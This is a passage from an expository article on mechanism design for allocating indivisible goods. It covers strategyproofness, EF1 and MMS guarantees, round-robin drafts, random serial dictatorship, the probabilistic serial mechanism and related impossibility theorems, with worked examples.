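The designer can guarantee much more if she knows that the reports are true. Babaioff and Manaker Morag point to a greedy algorithm called bag-filling, which guarantees each agent half her MMS for any number of agents and goods. It gives away very valuable goods one at a time, then fills a bag until some agent considers it worth half her MMS, gives it to her and starts again. The algorithm is neutral and non-bossy but not strategyproof. The best known guarantee is slightly above $3/4$ of the MMS, and no algorithm can always give every agent her full MMS.

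### Why EF1 leaves most goods unassigned

EF1 restricts the quotas even more. If an agent other than the last has a quota of 2 or more, a later agent might value two of the goods the earlier agent takes far above everything else, and removing one of them would not end the envy. So every agent but the last must have a quota of at most 1.

The last agent's quota can't exceed 2. If she took three goods, an agent with one good who valued all the goods about equally would envy her even after one of the three was removed. Her quota can be 2 if every other agent's quota is exactly 1. Each of the others then picks a good while both of the last agent's goods are still available, so she prefers her own good to either of those two alone.

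A mechanism that satisfies the three axioms and EF1 therefore allocates at most $n+1$ goods. With 5 agents and 1,000 goods, it leaves at least 994 unassigned. If the goods were nearly identical, no agent would get more than 2, although an EF1 division could give everyone 200.

Discarding those 994 goods doesn't lower the MMS guarantee, which was already so weak that the last agent needs only two goods to meet it. With quotas of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, her worst case is that the others take four goods she values very highly, leaving 996 that she values at about 1 each. Her MMS is then about 996 and she gets about 2, which is again $1/498$ of her MMS.

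### Taking turns

Round-robin picking is a draft that repeats the same order every round. Like every draft, it is neutral and non-bossy. If agents are honest, it is also envy-free up to one good (EF1), because each agent makes her first pick before anyone else's second, her second before anyone else's third, and so on. If we remove the first good another agent picked, we can match each good left in that agent's bundle with one that she picked earlier and likes at least as much.

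Round-robin therefore hands out all 1,000 goods fairly, but it isn't strategyproof. Suppose two agents pick in the order $1, 2, 1, 2$ and have these values:

| Agent | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

If both are honest, agent 1 takes $a$, agent 2 takes $b$, agent 1 takes $c$ and agent 2 gets $d$. Each ends up with goods worth 14. But agent 2 ranks $a$ last, so agent 1 can wait to take it. If she takes $b$ first, agent 2 takes $c$, agent 1 takes $a$ and agent 2 gets $d$. Agent 1 then has goods worth 17, and agent 2 has goods worth 11.

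Keeping the order secret until everyone has reported doesn't always remove the incentive to lie. *Who Picks First?* gives an example with five goods in which a draw decides whether the order is $1, 2, 1, 2, 2$ or $2, 1, 2, 1, 1$. Agent 1 ranks the goods $a, b, c, d, e$ and agent 2 ranks them $a, c, d, b, e$. If agent 1 reports $a, c, b, d, e$, she still gets $a$ and $b$ under the first order, but under the second she gets $b$, $c$ and $e$ instead of $b$, $d$ and $e$. Against agent 2's report, the lie never hurts her, and it helps if the second order is drawn.

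No other picking order avoids the problem. To satisfy EF1, a draft must proceed in rounds, with everyone's first pick before anyone's second. If at least two agents pick more than once, some agent must wait for another to pick between two of their own turns, so the draft isn't strategyproof.

### Which axiom is to blame?

Round-robin shows that giving up strategyproofness is enough to achieve EF1. It is less clear whether giving up neutrality or non-bossiness would also be enough.

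#### Two agents

Amanatidis and colleagues proved in 2017 that, with additive values and five or more goods, no strategyproof mechanism that divides all the goods between two agents is EF1. They didn't assume neutrality, and non-bossiness holds automatically when two agents share all the goods, so neither property causes the conflict between strategyproofness and EF1.

*Who Picks First?* shows that the conflict starts at four goods for neutral mechanisms. EF1 must hold here for all positive additive values that fit the agents' rankings of single goods. The theorem assumes only weak strategyproofness, which rules out misreports that get the agent a bundle that is better for all such values.

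The proof is short with four goods. EF1 requires each agent to get two goods, because an agent with one could still envy the other's three after one of those three is removed. When both agents rank the goods $a, b, c, d$, EF1 also requires each of them to get one of $a$ and $b$. Let agent 1 be the one who gets $a$, and suppose her other good is $c$.

1. If both agents rank $b, d, a, c$ instead, neutrality gives agent 1 the first and third goods in that ranking, $b$ and $a$.
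2. If agent 1 then reports $a, b, c, d$, she must still get $a$ and $b$. They are her two favourites, and she could get them by returning to her previous report. Agent 2 is left with $c$ and $d$.
3. Agent 2, who ranks $b, d, a, c$, can now report $a, b, c, d$ as well. She then gets $b$ and $d$, her two favourites, so she gains by lying.

If agent 1's other good is $d$, the same argument works with $b, c, d, a$ in place of $b, d, a, c$.

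With exactly four goods, a strategyproof mechanism can be EF1 if it doesn't have to be neutral. *Who Picks First?* attributes the following example to Amanatidis and colleagues. The designer fixes two pairs, say $\{a, b\}$ and $\{c, d\}$. Agent 1 takes the good she prefers from the first pair, agent 2 takes the good she prefers from the second, and each also gets the good the other left. Neither can gain by lying, since each makes one choice from a fixed pair and can't influence the other's choice. The rule is EF1 because removing the good that the other agent chose from the other agent's bundle leaves only the good that an agent turned down, which she likes no more than the one she took.

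The rule isn't neutral, because the pairs depend on the names of the goods. It can also be very inefficient. If agent 1 ranks $c, d, a, b$ and agent 2 ranks $a, b, c, d$, agent 1 gets $a$ and $d$ while agent 2 gets $b$ and $c$. Both would be better off if agent 1 traded $a$ for agent 2's $c$.

#### Three or more agents

With a third agent, a mechanism can restore neutrality by using her ranking to form the pairs. *Who Picks First?* describes such a rule for cases where some agents get one good and at least two others get two. For example, with three agents and five goods, agent 1 takes her favourite good. The next two goods in her ranking form one pair, and the last two form the other. Agent 2 chooses first from the first pair, and agent 3 chooses first from the second.

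This rule is neutral, strategyproof and EF1, and it allocates all five goods, but it is bossy. Suppose agents 2 and 3 both rank $b, c, d, e, a$. If agent 1 reports $a, b, c, d, e$, she gets $a$, agent 2 gets $b$ and $e$, and agent 3 gets $c$ and $d$. If she reports $a, d, e, b, c$ instead, she still gets $a$, but agent 2 gets $c$ and $d$ and agent 3 gets $b$ and $e$.

Requiring non-bossiness therefore limits the allocation further here, because three agents could then share at most four goods. The general version of the rule can allocate up to $2n-1$ goods instead of $n+1$. That is still few when there are 1,000 goods, and nobody has settled whether a bossy mechanism can be neutral, strategyproof and EF1 when three or more agents get at least two goods each. Babaioff and Manaker Morag also leave open how much of the MMS can be guaranteed to more than two agents by strategyproof mechanisms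 without neutrality, or without non-bossiness.

#### Efficiency in place of neutrality and non-bossiness

Requiring efficiency brings back the conflict even for mechanisms that are bossy and not neutral. *Who Picks First?* reports two such results from 2026. In both, an allocation is efficient if no other allocation is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, when bundles are compared good by good. Coreno and Balbuzanov proved that no efficient rule is both EF1 and weakly strategyproof in their model, where the set of goods can vary. Gian Caspari proved a similar result for any number of agents who each receive the same number of goods (two or more).

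Coreno and Balbuzanov also proved an impossibility for rules that hand out every good and respect a priority order, meaning that no agent envies anyone with lower priority. They conjectured that handing out every good, EF1 and weak strategyproofness are incompatible even without these extra conditions. The rule with two fixed pairs shows that the three are compatible for some fixed sets of goods, but it doesn't refute the conjecture for rules that must work for sets of different sizes.

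Caspari proposed a strategyproof alternative called a booster draft. The designer divides the goods into fixed pools with one good per agent, and agents pick one good from each pool in an order that reverses from pool to pool. With two agents and four goods, this is the rule with two fixed pairs. With more pools, the guarantee is weaker than EF1. If each agent gets $k$ goods, removing the best $\lceil k/2 \rceil$ goods from the envied bundle and the worst $\lceil k/2 \rceil$ from the agent's own eliminates envy.

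Six goods are enough for EF1 to fail. Agent 1 picks first from the first and third pools, and agent 2 may value one good in each of those pools far above everything else. If agent 1 takes both, agent 2 still envies agent 1 after either one is removed.

### Equilibria and weaker incentive conditions

An alternative is to keep round-robin and ask how fair it is when agents lie. Amanatidis and colleagues showed that with additive values, the game in which agents submit rankings to a round-robin mechanism always has a pure Nash equilibrium, and that every such equilibrium produces an allocation that is EF1 with respect to the agents' true values.

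The earlier manipulation is an example. Agent 1 has her two favourite goods, so she can't do better, and agent 2 can't get more than $c$ and $d$ once agent 1 has taken $b$. Agent 2 envies agent 1 because she values her own goods at 11 and agent 1's at 12. Without $b$, though, agent 1's bundle is worth only 2 to her. The lie lowers the value agent 2 receives by three units without violating EF1. The drawback is that agents need to predict one another's reports to reach an equilibrium.

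A designer can also settle for a weaker incentive condition. Drafts are not obviously manipulable, meaning no lie can improve an agent's worst case or her best case. In the example, if agent 1 picks honestly, she gets at least her first and third choices, worth 14, and at best $a$ and $b$, worth 17. If she takes $b$ first, her best case is the same, but if agent 2 takes $a$ next, she ends up with $b$ and $c$, worth 11.

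### Quotas that are fair on average

The limits on serial-quota mechanisms concern the worst case. If the designer has some idea of how agents value the goods, she can instead choose quotas that are fair on average. Later agents get larger quotas to compensate them for having less choice, and the mechanism remains strategyproof.

*Constrained Serial Dictatorships Can Be Fair* (Bouveret, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate such quotas. It assumes that every agent's favourite good has the same value $s_1$, her second choice the value $s_2$, and so on, and that agents draw their rankings from a known distribution. One possible aim is to maximise the lowest expected value among the agents. The calculation matters because there are many possible quotas. For example, five agents can share 17 picks in 5,985 ways.

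The algorithm starts with no picks and repeatedly gives another pick to the agent with the lowest expected value. Suppose two agents share five goods, with values of 50, 10, 4, 2 and 1, and all rankings are equally likely.

| Quotas | Agent 1's expected value | Agent 2's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50 | 42 |
| 1 and 2 | 50 | 49.6 |
| 1 and 3 | 50 | 52.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 60 | 40.2 |

The last step leaves the worse-off agent with even less expected value, so the algorithm goes back to quotas of 1 and 3 and gives the leftover good to agent 2. This makes the quotas 1 and 4, with expected values of 50 and 53.6.

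*Thou Shalt not Pick all Items if Thou are First* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives another example in which fairness lowers total value only slightly. Three agents share seven goods worth 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Quotas of 2, 2 and 3 give them expected values of 13, 12 and 12. Quotas of 3, 2 and 2 maximize the total and give expected values of 18, 11.2 and 8. The total rises only from 37 to 37.2, while the last agent loses a third of her expected value.

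The best quotas also depend on the aim. With four agents and ten goods valued from 10 down to 1, quotas of 2, 2, 2 and 4 maximize the lowest expected value, while 2, 2, 3 and 3 maximize the product of the expected values. Bouveret and colleagues also tested five agents with up to 300 goods. When they chose quotas to maximize the lowest expected value, the agents' shares of the total value approached equality as the number of goods grew.

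These averages depend on how similar the agents' tastes are. If the three agents sharing seven goods all rank them the same way, quotas of 2, 2 and 3 give them values of 13, 9 and 6. Quotas of 1, 2 and 4 would give them 7, 11 and 10, which raises the lowest value from 6 to 7.

A designer therefore has to estimate both values and similarity, and the 2023 version reports an attempt to do so with ice cream. Fifty-four people each rated 12 flavours out of 62. On average, they gave their favourite 91.4 points out of 100, their second choice 76.6 and their last choice 5.3. The estimated similarity of their tastes was 0.74, on a scale from 0 for independent rankings to 1 for identical ones. That figure is probably much too high, because with so few participants, fewer than two people on average rated both flavours in a given pair, and a pair that only one person rated counts as complete agreement.

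Quotas can guarantee each agent its MMS if the assumed values are right. In the example with five goods, each agent's MMS is 17, and with quotas of 1 and 4, agent 1 always gets 50 and agent 2 at least 17. This guarantee can disappear when the assumed values are wrong. With seven goods and quotas of 2, 2 and 3, for example, the last agent may value only three goods, and the other two agents may take all three.

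## Can a lottery restore equal treatment?

No deterministic mechanism can treat two agents with the same ranking equally, but a lottery can at least give them equal chances. Many universities do this by giving each student a random time slot for choosing a room. Such a lottery is still strategyproof and neutral, but it can be inefficient even if every allocation it might select is efficient.

### Comparing lotteries

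Suppose there are as many objects as agents and each agent must receive exactly one. A mechanism now selects a random allocation, which specifies the probability $p_i(x)$ that agent $i$ gets object $x$. Each agent's probabilities add up to 1, and so do each object's. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, every such set of probabilities comes from some lottery over ordinary allocations.

Agents still report only rankings of objects, which don't settle every comparison between lotteries. An agent who ranks $a, b, c$ might prefer $b$ for certain to an even chance of $a$ or $c$, or the reverse. But one lottery is clearly better if it gives her at least as high a chance of her favourite, of one of her two favourites, and so on, with a higher chance at some point. Formally, $p_i$ stochastically dominates $q_i$ if the two differ and, for every object $x$,

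$$\sum_{y \mathrel{R_i} x} p_i(y) \geq \sum_{y \mathrel{R_i} x} q_i(y).$$

A mechanism is strategyproof if the lottery an agent gets by reporting honestly always equals or dominates every lottery she could get by misreporting. Honesty then maximizes her expected utility for any values of the objects that fit her ranking. A mechanism is non-bossy if a change in an agent's report cannot change anyone else's probabilities without changing her own. Neutrality and anonymity carry over, with probabilities in place of objects. Anonymity now implies equal treatment of equals, meaning that agents with identical reports receive identical lotteries.

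### Random serial dictatorship

Random serial dictatorship (RSD) draws an order of the agents uniformly at random and lets them pick in that order. If $f^{\pi}$ is the serial dictatorship with order $\pi$, then

$$\text{RSD}(R) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} f^{\pi}(R).$$

RSD, like a serial-quota mechanism with a random order, is strategyproof because the agents' reports don't affect the draw. It is neutral because every serial dictatorship is neutral. It is anonymous because renaming the agents only rearranges the orders, which are all equally likely. It is also ex-post efficient, meaning that every allocation it can select is Pareto efficient.

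Random serial dictatorship gives the same assignment probabilities as handing out the objects at random and then running top trading cycles. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Tayfun Sönmez proved this in 1998, as Manea (2009) notes in *Asymptotic ordinal inefficiency of random serial dictatorship*.

#### An inefficient lottery over efficient allocations

Suppose agents 1 and 2 rank the objects $a, b, c, d$, and agents 3 and 4 rank them $b, a, d, c$. Under RSD, the first two pickers always take $a$ and $b$. Agent 1's result depends on when she picks:

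- If she picks first, she gets $a$.
- If she picks second, she gets $a$ if agent 3 or 4 picked first, and $b$ if agent 2 did.
- If she picks third, she gets $c$.
- If she picks last, she gets $c$ if agent 3 or 4 picked third, and $d$ if agent 2 did.

Her chance of $a$ is therefore $\frac14 + \frac14 \cdot \frac23 = \frac{5}{12}$. Her other chances follow in the same way, and the other agents' chances follow by symmetry.

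| Agents | Ranking | RSD: chances of $a, b, c, d$ | A better lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $a, b, c, d$ | $5/12,\ 1/12,\ 5/12,\ 1/12$ | $1/2,\ 0,\ 1/2,\ 0$ |
| 3 and 4 | $b, a, d, c$ | $1/12,\ 5/12,\ 1/12,\ 5/12$ | $0,\ 1/2,\ 0,\ 1/2$ |

The last column is better for everyone, whatever values they attach to the objects. Agent 1, for example, trades a $1/12$ chance of $b$ for a $1/12$ chance of $a$, and a $1/12$ chance of $d$ for a $1/12$ chance of $c$. A coin flip can produce these lotteries by giving agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 either $a, c, b, d$ or $c, a, d, b$, respectively.

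After the draw, nobody can arrange such a trade. If agents 1 and 2 pick first, agent 2 gets $b$ and would rather have $a$, but agent 1 has it and wants to keep it. If agents 3 and 4 pick first, agent 4 gets $a$ and would rather have $b$, but agent 3 has it. Agents 2 and 4 could both gain only by agreeing before the draw to give up these less preferred objects if they win them.

### Which lotteries are efficient?

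In *A new solution to the random assignment problem* (2001), Bogomolnaia and Moulin introduced a standard that excludes such losses. A random allocation is ordinally efficient if no other random allocation gives every agent either the same lottery or one that dominates it. Andrew McLennan proved in 2002 that this is equivalent to being efficient for at least one set of utilities that fits the agents' rankings.

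But those may not be the agents' actual utilities. Suppose three agents all rank $a, b, c$, and each has an equal chance of each object. This is ordinally efficient because, when everyone has the same ranking, one agent can get a dominating lottery only at another's expense. Now suppose that the agents have these values:

| Agent | Values of $a, b, c$ | Expected value with equal chances | Expected value if agent 1 gets $b$ and the others toss a coin for $a$ |
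|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 9, 0 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 2 | 10, 1, 0 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 3 | 10, 1, 0 | 3.7 | 5 |

All three would gain, but a mechanism that uses only rankings can't identify agent 1 as the one who would settle for $b$. Heo and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, unambiguous efficiency, which requires a random allocation to be efficient for every set of utilities that fits the rankings. It implies efficiency for the agents' actual utilities, which implies ordinal efficiency, which implies ex-post efficiency. For allocations without randomness, all these standards are equivalent to Pareto efficiency.

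Equal treatment can be very inefficient by the stricter standard. When $n$ agents share a ranking, the mechanism must give each of them a $1/n$ chance of every object. Heo and colleagues give an example in which agent 1 values her top two objects almost equally and everyone else cares almost only about the top one. With 100 agents, and utilities from 0 for the worst object to 1 for the best, agent 1's expected utility could rise from about 0.02 to nearly 1 without harming anyone.

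RSD is also often ordinally inefficient. Manea proved that as the number of different objects grows, the share of preference profiles at which RSD is ordinally efficient falls to zero. Inefficiency can still occur when there are many copies of each object, as with places at schools, but Manea cites a result by Yeon-Koo Che and Fuhito Kojima that it becomes small when the number of copies is large compared with the number of types.

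#### Waste when agents can refuse objects

If agents can rank some objects as unacceptable, RSD can also waste objects. Suppose four agents share three objects, and each agent accepts only two of them. Agent 1 prefers $a$ to $c$, agent 2 prefers $b$ to $c$, and agents 3 and 4 prefer $b$ to $a$. If agents 1 and 2 pick first, they take $a$ and $b$, and nobody takes $c$. This happens with probability $1/6$. Agent 1 also ends up with nothing with probability $1/6$, when she picks last and $a$ and $c$ are both gone.

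No single draw wastes anything, because agent 1 is unassigned only when someone else has $c$. But across the lottery, $c$ and agent 1 are each unassigned with probability $1/6$, in different draws, so shifting probability could give her $c$ more often without changing anyone else's chances. Basteck and Ehlers (2026) prove in *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* that every strategyproof and ex-post efficient mechanism that treats equals equally wastes at least this much at some profile. With four agents or three objects, RSD never wastes more.

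### The probabilistic serial mechanism

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proposed an ordinally efficient alternative, the probabilistic serial mechanism. It treats each object as a loaf of bread. All agents eat at the same speed, and each eats from her favourite remaining loaf until she has eaten one loaf's worth in total. The share of each loaf that she eats is her chance of getting that object.

In the four-agent example, agents 1 and 2 share $a$ while agents 3 and 4 share $b$. Both run out at the same time, after which agents 1 and 2 share $c$ and agents 3 and 4 share $d$. This produces the better lottery in the table.

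The mechanism is ordinally efficient because any improvement would need a cycle of agents who each want to trade part of their share for part of the next agent's. An agent starts eating a loaf only after every loaf she prefers has run out, so each loaf in the cycle would have to run out before the previous one, which is impossible.

It is also envy-free, meaning that each agent's lottery equals or dominates everyone else's according to her own ranking. While any of her $k$ favourite loaves remain, she eats only from those, so nobody can eat more of them in total than she does. RSD lacks this property, as an example with three agents shows:

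| Agent | Ranking | RSD: chances of $a, b, c$ | Probabilistic serial: chances of $a, b, c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a, b, c$ | $1/2,\ 1/6,\ 1/3$ | $1/2,\ 1/4,\ 1/4$ |
| 2 | $a, c, b$ | $1/2,\ 0,\ 1/2$ | $1/2,\ 0,\ 1/2$ |
| 3 | $b, a, c$ | $0,\ 5/6,\ 1/6$ | $0,\ 3/4,\ 1/4$ |

Under RSD, agent 1 has a $2/3$ chance of getting $a$ or $b$, while agent 3 has a $5/6$ chance. If agent 1 likes $b$ almost as much as $a$, she envies agent 3. Under the probabilistic serial mechanism, both have a $3/4$ chance.

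However, agents can gain by lying. If agent 3 reports $a, b, c$, she helps eat $a$ first and then shares $b$ with agent 1. Her chances of getting $a$, $b$ and $c$ become $1/3$, $1/2$ and $1/6$. Her chance of $b$ falls from $3/4$ to $1/2$, but her chance of avoiding $c$ rises from $3/4$ to $5/6$. If she values $b$ at 10, $a$ at 9 and $c$ at 0, her expected value rises from 7.5 to 8.

Such lies always involve a trade-off, because no misreport gives an agent a lottery that dominates the one she gets by reporting honestly. *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility* (2020) attributes this result to Bogomolnaia and Moulin. In *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem*, Mennle and Seuken (2016) identify which part of strategyproofness fails. If an agent swaps two neighbouring objects in her report, a strategyproof mechanism can't change her chances of any other object. The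 probabilistic serial mechanism satisfies this for objects ranked above the pair but not for those below. When agent 3 swaps $a$ and $b$, her chance of $c$ changes. The mechanism is still anonymous, neutral and non-bossy.

Manea reports that Parag Pathak compared the probabilistic serial mechanism with random serial dictatorship (RSD) using data on student placement in New York City. The probabilistic serial lottery dominated the RSD lottery for about half of the students, and the RSD lottery dominated for about 6%. For the rest, neither lottery dominated the other.

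### Four impossibility theorems

RSD is strategyproof, ex-post efficient and treats equals equally. Strengthening any one of these properties leaves no mechanism that satisfies all three. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved this for ordinal efficiency, which is stronger than ex-post efficiency. Zhou (1990), in *On a conjecture by Gale about one-sided matching problems*, had already proved a similar result for mechanisms in which agents report utilities. Nesterov (2017), in *Fairness and efficiency in strategy-proof object allocation mechanisms*, strengthened fairness instead, and Bade (2016), in *Fairness and group-strategyproofness clash in assignment problems*, strengthened the incentive condition.

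| Theorem | Incentives | Efficiency | Fairness | Impossible with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Strategyproof | Efficient for the reported utilities | Equal treatment of equals | 3 or more agents |
| Bogomolnaia and Moulin | Strategyproof | Ordinally efficient | Equal treatment of equals | 4 or more agents |
| Nesterov | Strategyproof | Ex-post efficient | Envy-free | 3 or more agents |
| Bade | Group strategyproof | Ex-post efficient | Equal treatment of equals | 3 or more agents |

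In Zhou's setting, equals are agents who report the same utilities, not just the same ranking. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser had proposed a mechanism for it in 1979, in which agents start with equal shares of every object and trade them at market prices. The resulting allocation is efficient and envy-free, but agents can gain by misreporting their utilities.

#### Why envy-freeness is too much to ask

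The three-agent example is enough to prove Nesterov's theorem for three agents. The argument comes from a working paper, *Fairness and Efficiency in a Random Assignment* (2014). Suppose a mechanism is ex-post efficient and envy-free. When the agents rank $a, b, c$; $a, c, b$; and $b, a, c$, these properties determine every probability:

1. Agent 3 never gets $a$, because whoever had $b$ would gladly swap with her. Agents 1 and 2 both rank $a$ first, so each must get it with probability $1/2$ to prevent envy.
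2. Agent 2 never gets $b$, because agent 3 would gladly swap whatever she had for it. So agent 2 gets $c$ with probability $1/2$.
3. Agents 1 and 3 both rank $c$ last, so they must share the remaining half of $c$ equally. Agent 3 therefore gets $c$ with probability $1/4$.

Now suppose agent 3 reports $a, b, c$. All three agents rank $a$ first, so each gets it with probability $1/3$. Agent 2 still never gets $b$, because she and whoever had $c$ would both gain by swapping, so she gets $c$ with probability $2/3$. Agents 1 and 3 share the remaining third of $c$, so each gets it with probability $1/6$. By lying, agent 3 has lowered her chance of getting her last choice from $1/4$ to $1/6$, so the mechanism is not strategyproof. The same lie that works against the probabilistic serial mechanism therefore works against every mechanism that is ex-post efficient and envy-free.

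Nesterov also shows that, with four or more agents, no ordinally efficient and strategyproof mechanism can guarantee a different kind of fairness, in which everyone's lottery is at least as good as an equal chance of every object.

#### Why ordinal efficiency is too much to ask

Bogomolnaia and Moulin's theorem requires at least four agents because, with three or fewer, ex-post efficiency and ordinal efficiency coincide, so RSD has both. Mennle and Seuken prove a slightly stronger version by comparing two profiles. In both, agents 1 and 2 rank $a, b, c, d$ and agent 4 ranks $a, d, b, c$. Agent 3 ranks $a, b, d, c$ in one profile and $b, a, d, c$ in the other. These two rankings differ only in the order of $a$ and $b$, so strategyproofness requires agent 3's chance of $c$ to be the same in both profiles.

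To calculate that chance, they start from the profile where everyone ranks $a, b, c, d$ and has a $1/4$ chance of each object. If agent 4 moves $d$ above $c$, her chances of $a$ and $b$ must stay at $1/4$. She can't have any chance of $c$, because the other agents would then have some chance of $d$ and would prefer to trade it for her chance of $c$. She therefore gets $d$ with probability $1/2$.

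Repeating such steps leads to both profiles. Agent 3's chance of $c$ is exactly $1/6$ when she ranks $a$ first but at most $1/12$ when she ranks $b$ first, so no mechanism can have all three properties.

#### Why group strategyproofness is too much to ask

For lotteries, group strategyproofness requires that any joint misreport that changes a member's lottery leave some member with one that her honest lottery dominates. Suppose a mechanism satisfies this along with ex-post efficiency and equal treatment of equals. Three agents truly rank $a, b, c$, so each has a $1/3$ chance of each object. Consider two possible lies:

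- If only agent 3 lies and reports $b, a, c$, efficiency means that she never gets $a$. Agents 1 and 2 each get it with probability $1/2$.
- If only agent 2 lies and reports $a, c, b$, her chance of $a$ stays at $1/3$, but she never gets $b$. Agents 1 and 3 each get $a$ with probability $1/3$ and $b$ with probability $1/2$.

Now suppose both lie. Agent 2 still ranks $a$ first, so by strategyproofness her chance of getting it is $1/2$, the same as when only agent 3 lies. Agent 3's top two objects are still $a$ and $b$, so her chance of getting one of them is $5/6$, the same as when only agent 2 lies.

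Compared with honest reporting, agent 2's chance of getting her favourite rises from $1/3$ to $1/2$, and agent 3's chance of avoiding her last choice rises from $2/3$ to $5/6$. Neither agent's honest lottery dominates her new one, so the mechanism isn't group strategyproof.

Under RSD, these lies lead to the profile in the three-agent table. If agent 2 values $a$, $b$ and $c$ at 10, 1 and 0, her expected value rises from 3.7 to 5. If agent 3 values them at 10, 9 and 0, hers rises from 6.3 to 7.5. The lies let the two agents act on differences in how strongly they prefer one object to another, which their honest rankings don't show.

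A group can sometimes gain by misreporting, however strongly its members prefer one object to another. In the earlier four-agent example, suppose agents 1 and 2 report $a, c, b, d$ and agents 3 and 4 report $b, d, a, c$. Agents 1 and 2 then always share $a$ and $c$, and the others always share $b$ and $d$, so all four get the better lottery. Zhang (2019), in *Efficient and fair assignment mechanisms are strongly group manipulable*, proves that a group can gain in this way under any ex-post efficient mechanism that treats equals equally and meets two further fairness conditions.

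### Non-bossy but not group strategyproof

For deterministic mechanisms with strict preferences and one object per agent, group strategyproofness is equivalent to strategyproofness and non-bossiness together. This equivalence fails for lotteries. RSD is strategyproof, and Bade proves that it is non-bossy, but it is not group strategyproof.

Suppose an agent changes her report and her overall probabilities stay the same. Under each picking order, the object she gets by reporting honestly is at least as good as the one she gets by lying. If it were strictly better under any order, her honest lottery would dominate the other, but the two lotteries are the same. So under each order, both reports must give her the same object. Each serial dictatorship is non-bossy, so everyone else's object also stays the same under each order, and their overall probabilities don't change.

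The same proof works for a lottery over any strategyproof and non-bossy mechanisms. Strategyproofness is needed because otherwise a gain under one mechanism could cancel out a loss under another. Bade gives an example with three mechanisms in which agent 1's report determines the whole allocation. Each is non-bossy because agent 1 can't change the others' objects without changing her own. If one of the three is chosen at random, agent 1 has an equal chance of each object whatever she reports. But agent 2 never gets $a$ if agent 1 reports $a, b, c$, and gets it with probability $2/3$ otherwise.

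The proof of the deterministic equivalence also has a step that fails for lotteries. That step changes each group member's ranking so that the object she gets by lying comes first. But agents rank objects, not lotteries, so there may be no report that puts the lottery she gets by lying above all the others.

### Hierarchies of monarchies and diarchies

Heo and colleagues ask how much randomness unambiguous efficiency allows. Suppose two agents each have some chance of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and both rank them in that order. One may like $b$ almost as much as $a$, while the other likes it barely more than $c$. Both would then gain if the first gave up some of her chances of $a$ and $c$ for some of the other's chance of $b$. In an unambiguously efficient allocation, two agents can therefore have chances of at most two objects in common. This alone rules out equal treatment when three or more agents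 share a ranking, because two objects aren't enough for three agents and their identical lotteries would have to include at least three.

Their theorem adds strategyproofness, neutrality, non-bossiness and a condition called bounded invariance. Under bounded invariance, an agent who changes only the part of her ranking below some object can't change anyone's chance of that object. A mechanism satisfies all five conditions if and only if it is a hierarchy of monarchies and diarchies. Such a mechanism starts with one unit of each object and works as follows:

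1. A fixed rule names either one agent (a monarchy) or two (a diarchy).
2. A single agent takes as much as she can of her favourite remaining object, then of her next favourite, and so on until her chances add up to 1. If there are two agents, a weighted coin decides who picks first, and each receives the resulting chances.
3. The mechanism subtracts these chances from the supply and returns to the first step. If only a fraction of some object remains, the rule must name a single agent next.

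The rule can consider which agents have already had their turn and how many objects each pair of them has in common, but not which objects these are. In an example from Heo and colleagues, agents 1 and 2 go first, and agent 1 wins the toss with probability $1/3$. If they end up with exactly one object in common, agents 5, 4 and 3 follow, one at a time.

| Turn | Agent | Ranking | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
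| First | 1 | $a, e, d, c, b$ | $a$ with probability $1/3$, $e$ with $2/3$ |
| First | 2 | $a, b, d, e, c$ | $a$ with probability $2/3$, $b$ with $1/3$ |
| Second | 5 | $b, a, c, e, d$ | $b$ with probability $2/3$, $c$ with $1/3$ |
| Third | 4 | $a, e, b, c, d$ | $e$ with probability $1/3$, $c$ with $2/3$ |
| Fourth | 3 | $b, e, c, a, d$ | $d$ for certain |

If agent 1 wins the toss, she takes $a$ and agent 2 takes $b$. Otherwise agent 2 takes $a$ and agent 1 takes $e$. Agent 5 then takes the remaining $2/3$ of $b$ and fills the rest of her lottery with $c$, since $a$ is gone. Agent 3 gets her last choice for certain. If agents 1 and 2 had no object in common, agents 3 and 4 would instead toss a fair coin before agent 5's turn.

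Serial dictatorships are the special case in which the rule always names one agent and the order never changes. The number of hierarchies grows much faster than the number of serial dictatorships, even if we ignore the coins' weights. But only agents who share a turn can receive equal treatment, and at most two agents can share a turn. If ten agents have the same ranking and take turns in pairs with fair coins, each agent in the first pair has an even chance of getting the best or second-best object, while each agent in the last pair has an even chance of getting the ninth or tenth.

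With three agents, the only mechanisms left are serial dictatorships in which a coin toss may decide the order of two neighbouring agents. The third agent always picks first or always picks last, so three agents with the same ranking can't all be treated equally. Bounded invariance follows from the other conditions in this case, and Heo and colleagues leave open whether it does with more agents.

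If a mechanism only has to be ordinally efficient, three agents can share a turn, with their order drawn at random, as long as no fraction of an object remains from earlier turns. Heo and colleagues note that these larger hierarchies are still strategyproof, neutral, non-bossy and boundedly invariant. Three agents with the same ranking can then receive equal treatment, but Bogomolnaia and Moulin's theorem shows that this cannot be guaranteed in general for four or more. Nobody has yet characterized all the ordinally efficient mechanisms with these four properties.

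Hierarchies of monarchies and diarchies also avoid the joint manipulations that affect RSD. Heo and colleagues prove that whenever a group's joint misreport changes a member's lottery, at least one member gets a lottery that is dominated by the one she would have received if the group had reported truthfully. The hierarchies are therefore group strategyproof as well as ex-post efficient. By Bade's theorem, this means they can't treat equals equally when there are three or more agents.

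## Is random serial dictatorship the only fair strategyproof lottery?

A designer can turn any deterministic mechanism into a lottery that treats equals equally by numbering the mechanism's roles and drawing at random which agent plays each one. If the mechanism is strategyproof, non-bossy and neutral, then by Svensson's theorem it is a serial dictatorship, and the draw turns it into random serial dictatorship (RSD) by definition. Without neutrality, there are far more mechanisms to start from. With four agents and four objects, there are over a million sequential dictatorships alone, and one might expect them to produce many different lotteries.

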